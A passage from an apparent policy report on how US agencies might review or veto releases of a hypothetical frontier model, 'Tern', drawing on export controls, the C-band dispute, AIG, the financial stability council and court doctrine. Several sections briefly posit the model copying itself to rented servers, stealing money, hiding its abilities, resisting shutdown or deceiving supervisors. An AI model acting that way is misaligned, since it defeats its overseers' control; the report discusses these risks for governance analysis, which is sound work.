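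If the FAA had had a veto in 2020, it might have blocked the auction for years, even though restricting some towers and replacing some equipment eventually solved the problem. No investigation has traced an accident to C-band 5G, but that doesn't prove the FCC was right, because the restrictions were in place during the riskiest period.

The case also complicates the argument for regulating uses instead of releases. The FAA kept aircraft safe by using powers over its own field, just as a bank supervisor could tell banks to stop using Tern. But airlines and passengers bore much of the burden of a release that someone else had approved, and the FAA's only strong threat was to disrupt the industry it regulates.

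### Deadlines that have consequences

A deadline seems to work best when an agency loses something by missing it. The export rule penalizes reviewing departments this way, and a statute could do the same to a regulator reviewing Tern. If nobody appealed, the export timetable would settle an objection within 53 days, which is slow for a frontier model but much faster than open-ended review. The drawback is that the regulator's silence would count as approval.

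The Cushman decision suggests that a central AI authority could not set a deadline for a regulator with its own statutory veto. Congress would have to put the deadline in the law and say whether a developer could restart the clock by withdrawing and refiling. Refiling is sometimes legitimate, since it can allow a foreign investor to negotiate a condition instead of being refused.

The central authority also needs a deadline, with a consequence for missing it. For example, a developer might get the right to ask a court to order a decision after 90 days. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be risky for models with downloadable weights.

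### Who should settle an objection

Agencies resolve most disagreements over export licences well below the president. Departments could be finding sensible compromises, or officials could be giving up valid objections because they don't want to ask a cabinet secretary for a signature. The published numbers fit both explanations, since the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't report whether the licences it granted over objections later caused harm.

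Escalation also sends disputes back to the White House, where critics of a central authority fear political pressure. A health regulator that disagreed with the authority about Tern could force the president to decide openly, but the decision could still be a bad one. Under the investment committee's rule, the president must announce the decision, so the public at least knows who was responsible.

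In hydropower, the last challenge to a condition can go to a court, which checks the evidence behind the condition but does not redesign the dam. This better protects the regulator's judgement, but it is slow, and judges may struggle to decide whether a biology test from last month supports a restriction on an AI model. A short hearing on disputed facts, like the one Congress added for hydropower in 2005, might be more useful to a developer than a lawsuit that ends after the model is obsolete.

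### Getting the evidence early

Departments sometimes object because they lack information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that important records about foreign buyers were spread over several systems, some of which reviewers could not easily open. Officials told the auditors that they had at times recommended refusal in order to trigger the dispute process, because it made BIS share more information. An agency reviewing Tern might do the same if it had only a summary of the test results and the central authority had the results themselves.

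The auditors also found that conditions agreed in committee may be missing from the final licence. Defense officials identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS said it had removed conditions from five, because those conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the transaction. Defense learned of the changes only when its staff looked up old licences while reviewing new ones. If a bank supervisor negotiated a limit on Tern's trading, the supervisor would need to see the final approval and have a right to object to changes.

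Hydropower agencies get involved before the owner applies, so they can ask for studies while there is time to do them. The FAA formally entered the C-band dispute a week before the auction and acted on aircraft nearly a year after the auction. For Tern, early involvement would mean telling a biosecurity agency about the model before training starts, when the developer could still filter the data or plan a laboratory trial.

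Early access would let more officials see trade secrets, and an agency might ask for studies it doesn't need. But the C-band case suggests that agencies can find narrower solutions when they have precise information.

### How closely a model release resembles these cases

Agencies rarely dispute export licences, but they would probably dispute frontier model releases more often, because almost every frontier model would be a hard case. Most licence applications cover familiar products and buyers, and companies don't bother to apply for many exports that they expect BIS to refuse. Harder cases also take longer. In fiscal 2022, applications involving China took about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all cases, according to testimony reported in the South China Morning Post.

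The investment figures have a similar gap because they leave out deals that investors never proposed. Hydropower dams on reservations or salmon rivers attract both binding conditions and bitter disputes, so a delay in one of these cases isn't proof that the condition caused it. The C-band dispute is famous because it went badly, but agencies settle many other spectrum questions without flight cancellations.

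Departments that review exports and investments also share an aim, national security, even if they interpret it differently. Regulators of medicines, banks and pathogens would have no such shared aim, so their disagreements over Tern would be more like those between FERC and a wildlife agency, or between the FCC and the FAA, where each agency protects something the other has no duty to value.

The decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Telephone companies could switch off towers, just as a developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers. The government can order a foreign owner to sell a business years after the purchase, though the owner may resist. Exporting technology is the closest to publishing weights, because the recipient can keep what it has learned. The export procedure is therefore the most relevant precedent for an open-weight release, but its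 reviewers usually know who the buyer is, whereas anyone could obtain Tern's weights once they were public.

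## Risks that cross agencies' legal remits

A bank supervisor's expertise and legal power both come from a statute that puts it in charge of banks, but Tern's effects are not limited to banks. If criminals used the model to break into hospitals and railways as well as banks, the supervisor could act only on the damage to banks.

Separate remits can allow the release of a seriously dangerous model. Suppose Congress lets each of five regulators veto any model that would do more than $1 billion of damage in its own field. None of them could veto a model that would do $600 million of damage in each field, although the total would be $3 billion.

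A risk can cross domains when one software flaw exposes many industries on the same day, or when many firms come to rely on the same model. A model could also escape its developer's control, a risk outside every existing regulator's field.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Nearly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. On October 21, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

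AI models helped find both flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found the flaws some weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the OpenAI model. Calif used only generally available models and thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem two years earlier.

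Details of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and organisations in many fields took services offline. Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) lists among them the Japanese financial groups Nomura and Mitsubishi UFJ, an airline, a railway, and Japan's finance ministry and tax agency. The French telecoms group Orange blocked access to some of its sites, and Finland's state IT provider shut down government web services overnight.

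The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks by the end of the first day. But Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed by October 22. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later described some successful exploitation. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Much of the known disruption was caused by the steps organisations took to protect themselves.

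A veto over GPT-5.6 might have done more harm than good here. The flaws had existed for decades, and blocking the model would have taken a useful tool away from the people looking for them. But attackers were also using tools written with AI's help, according to a security company quoted by Greig (2026) in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. To weigh these effects, an official would have to consider repairs and break-ins in every industry that uses PHP, which is not the job of a bank or health regulator. Extra vetoes would add little protection, because several agencies could recognise this danger from the same hacking test.

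### Many firms relying on one model

When the export-control order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, all its customers lost access at once. If hospitals had been using it to schedule operations and banks to screen payments, both would have needed a replacement the same day. A regulator that withdraws a popular model can therefore cause serious disruption.

Firms that use the same model can make the same mistakes. A faulty update to Tern might lead hundreds of lenders to reject the same good borrowers. Each lender's examiner might notice only a small rise in refusals, while the borrowers could not get a loan anywhere.

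Pre-release tests cannot measure this risk, because it depends on how many firms later choose Tern and whether they keep an alternative. The EU's rules on critical suppliers consider dependence, but only in finance, so they would not show how many hospitals also relied on Tern.

### Loss of control

Suppose Tern copies itself from the developer's computers to rented servers and steals money to pay for them. A bank supervisor would see a fraud and CISA would see an intrusion. The cause would lie in how the developer trained and contained Tern, which neither agency examines.

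Before a release, the relevant evidence would come from tests of whether Tern hides its abilities or resists shutdown. Knowing how banks fail or viruses spread is little help in judging such tests. To veto Tern over a bad result, a domain regulator would have to present the danger as a threat to its own field.

### What a cyber threshold leaves unmeasured

Executive Order 14409 covers only some of the risks that cross agencies' remits, because its threshold depends only on a model's cyber abilities. That threshold is suitable for software flaws like those in PHP, but it is a weak guide to other dangers.

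General-purpose models often improve at many tasks together, so a high hacking score may also be a rough sign of dangerous biological capability. The score would miss that danger if a developer limited a model's hacking skill but not its knowledge of viruses. It would be even less useful for specialised biology models such as Evo 2, because there is no reason to expect them to be good at hacking.

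Loss of control overlaps with hacking, because a model may need to exploit a flaw to escape a restricted computer. But a model could also deceive its supervisors without hacking anything. No benchmark of a model's abilities would detect firms' dependence on it, because that dependence isn't a property of the model.

### AIG before 2008

Before 2008, the risks of AIG, a giant American insurance group, crossed regulators' remits. State regulators supervised its insurance companies. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which specialised in savings banks, supervised the parent company because AIG also owned a small savings bank.

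The greatest danger came from AIG Financial Products, a unit that sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a particular debt goes bad. The unit's swaps covered $20 billion of debt in 2002 and $533 billion in 2007. The 2007 total included about $79 billion of complex securities, many tied to risky mortgages.

A bank that bought these swaps could show its own supervisor that it had protection, but it was much harder to see how many banks depended on AIG. When mortgage securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, the buyers demanded cash that the company did not have. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government's total commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

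The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, concluded in 2011 that the OTS was not capable of supervising such a large and complex company, did not recognise the risks of the swaps, and did not understand that it was responsible for the whole group. The swaps worked much like insurance, which state insurance regulators knew more about, but federal deregulation had barred those regulators from regulating the swaps.

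A banking regulator with a veto over Tern could end up in the OTS's position, with power over the whole model because of one of its uses. But the lesson is limited, because only six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report, and three dissenters pointed out that banks had also failed in countries with very different regulation. State regulators had expertise in insurance, yet the AIG life insurers they supervised still lost about $21 billion through a securities-lending programme that invested in mortgage bonds.

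### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

In 2010 Congress passed a law that abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for dangers across the financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council. The other voting members are the heads of eight federal financial agencies and an independent member with expertise in insurance, which has no general federal regulator.

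The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company could threaten US financial stability. At least two thirds of the serving voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who is therefore the only member with a veto. The company can ask for a hearing and challenge the decision in court.

The council can also recommend that an agency tighten its rules on a risky activity, and the agency must do so or explain within 90 days why it won't. By a two-thirds vote, the council can cancel a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that would endanger the banking system or financial stability, though it has apparently never done so.

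The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. By October 2018 none of the four was still designated. The council released GE Capital because it had shrunk, and later released AIG and Prudential. A judge overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, finding that the council had departed from its own guidance and failed to consider the costs of its decision.

Roy Woodall, the member with insurance expertise, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife and lost both times. A biosecurity agency on a similar council could also lose to members who knew less about the subject, though it would probably argue for more regulation, where Woodall argued for less.

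The council has had some influence without designating anyone. In 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission could not get a majority of commissioners to support new rules for money market funds, which many people use like bank accounts. The council then proposed recommending reforms, and the commission adopted its own version in 2014. Even so, the funds needed emergency support from the Federal Reserve in March 2020.

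Insurers and many Republicans have criticised the council as too powerful and not accountable enough. Others consider it too weak, because its members run the agencies whose failings it has to discuss and its chair belongs to the president's cabinet. It is also slow. It designated MetLife about 17 months after the company entered the last stage of review.

Congress created the council to look across agencies' remits, but the council could not designate Tern's developer either. It can designate only companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities, or hold at least 85% of their assets in them.

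### How far existing laws stretch

An agency that notices a gap might try to fill it with a law it already enforces. In 1996 the FDA decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Both classifications seemed to fit the legal definitions, which cover products intended to affect how the body works.

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim to authority over tobacco by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had this authority, it would have to ban cigarettes as unsafe, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed their sale would continue. The FDA had also said for decades that it lacked this authority. Congress granted it in 2009. The FDA could face similar legal trouble if it claimed that Tern was a medical device just because the model can discuss symptoms.

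Later Supreme Court decisions have made such claims harder. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

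To block a model release, a biosecurity agency might rely on the government's broad power to stop diseases from spreading. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used that power to halt evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the eviction ban take effect, because the law mainly concerned direct measures such as fumigation and disinfection. Blocking a general-purpose AI model would be at least as far from those measures as halting evictions was.

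Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no agency has the authority to restrict frontier models before they are deployed, although agencies may be able to regulate particular uses. The paper is sympathetic to approval regulation, which makes its doubts about existing powers more convincing. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order is a partial exception, because it used export law to take two models offline.

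| Regulator | What existing law covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Products whose makers intend a medical use | Tern sold as a general assistant |
| Bank supervisors | Banks, and some services that other companies perform for them | Tern's release to everyone else |
| FERC | Users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | A developer that does none of these things |
| CDC and Department of Agriculture | Laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins | Advice from a model about pathogens |
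| Commerce Department | Exports, including some access by foreigners in the United States | Most use by Americans at home, and most published software |

The regulators of medicines, banking, the grid and pathogens would all need a new statute before they could veto Tern's general release or attach binding conditions to it. They could advise a central body without a new statute. An executive order alone could not give them these powers, because the president also needs legal authority to make a developer wait for permission.

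Congress could reduce the problem created by *Loper Bright* by expressly letting an agency decide what counts as a serious danger. The agency would still need to act quickly. Mark and Scher explain that the White House can take up to 90 days to review an important proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. Congress can waive them, and might need to if the agency's test limits had to change with each generation of models.

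### Whether releasing a model is speech

A new statute could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are probably not protected, because they are instructions to a machine and people can't read or discuss them. Training algorithms are more likely to be protected, since engineers write them and use them to share ideas. What people write with a model is probably protected as their own speech.

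These are predictions, because when the paper appeared in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech. A developer could reply that a language model's main function is to produce expression, so the government can't restrict the model without restricting expression.

If a court agreed that releasing a model is speech, requiring a licence for it would be a *prior restraint*, a limit on speech before it happens. Such licensing schemes can be legal, but they generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. The government must also justify a refusal. This requirement conflicts with the drug approval model, which puts the burden of proof on the company. A long series of agency reviews would also be hard to defend as prompt.

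The government would have more freedom if a court decided that the rule applied regardless of what the model communicated. Courts have often upheld limits on what software does. For example, a federal court in Arizona allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, despite the defense that code is speech. By this reasoning, a rule against models that carry out cyberattacks should be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge.

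A veto over biological advice is more open to legal challenge because it targets information about a particular subject. The government would probably have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more than necessary. A narrow restriction on biological advice would meet that test more easily than blocking the whole model.

Still, the government has won such cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it stop an organisation from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, even without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons is similar to the danger in that case, but some courts might find the risk of losing control of an AI too abstract. A biosecurity veto might therefore survive a legal challenge more easily than a general power to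 block releases over unfamiliar risks.

### A council of AI regulators

Congress could create a council to vote on releases, with the FDA, a bank supervisor, FERC, CISA and a biosecurity agency as members. In the earlier example, the council could consider the full $3 billion of damage, while separate regulators would each see $600 million. It would also need a member responsible for loss of control, much as the financial council has one for insurance.

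A two-thirds rule would let the other members overrule the biosecurity agency about a virus that only that agency understood. Congress could require a larger majority to override the responsible agency's objection, but that would amount to a domain veto that the council could override. The council would also have to work far faster than the financial council did with MetLife.

A council would be more useful for managing dependence, which builds up gradually after a release. Without a veto over the release, it could still find out how many banks, hospitals and utilities relied on Tern, then recommend that their regulators require a backup. Each regulator would have to act or explain its refusal by a deadline, as financial regulators must.

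### A central authority for the remaining risks

Another option is to let each regulator keep its own field and give a central authority only the risks that no regulator covers. The boundary between the two would be hard to define. The PHP flaws affected banks, airlines and tax agencies, so each regulator might have expected the central authority to act while the authority waited for the regulators. The OTS misunderstood its responsibility even though it had legal power over all of AIG.

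It would be safer for the authority to cover every catastrophic risk, including those that a domain regulator also covers. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach, though it gives the Commerce Secretary exclusive power over imminent risks.

The major questions doctrine is a particular problem for an authority of this kind. Courts want Congress to be clear about what an agency may do, but this authority would exist partly to deal with dangers that nobody has listed yet. Congress could expressly allow it to block releases and name loss of control and attacks on several industries as examples of the dangers it covers. A vague power over any serious risk would be easier to challenge.

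A central authority would remove most of the need for domain vetoes over hacking, because it could consider every industry that shared the same software. It could also judge loss of control better than any domain regulator. Vetoes would do little about firms' dependence on a model, which begins only after release.

The biosecurity agency's veto is the hardest to replace, because a central authority could ignore the agency's advice about viruses and a council could outvote it. Making the agency's findings of fact binding would help, but the authority would still weigh them against Tern's benefits, and anyone who did not trust it to do that would still want the agency to have a veto.
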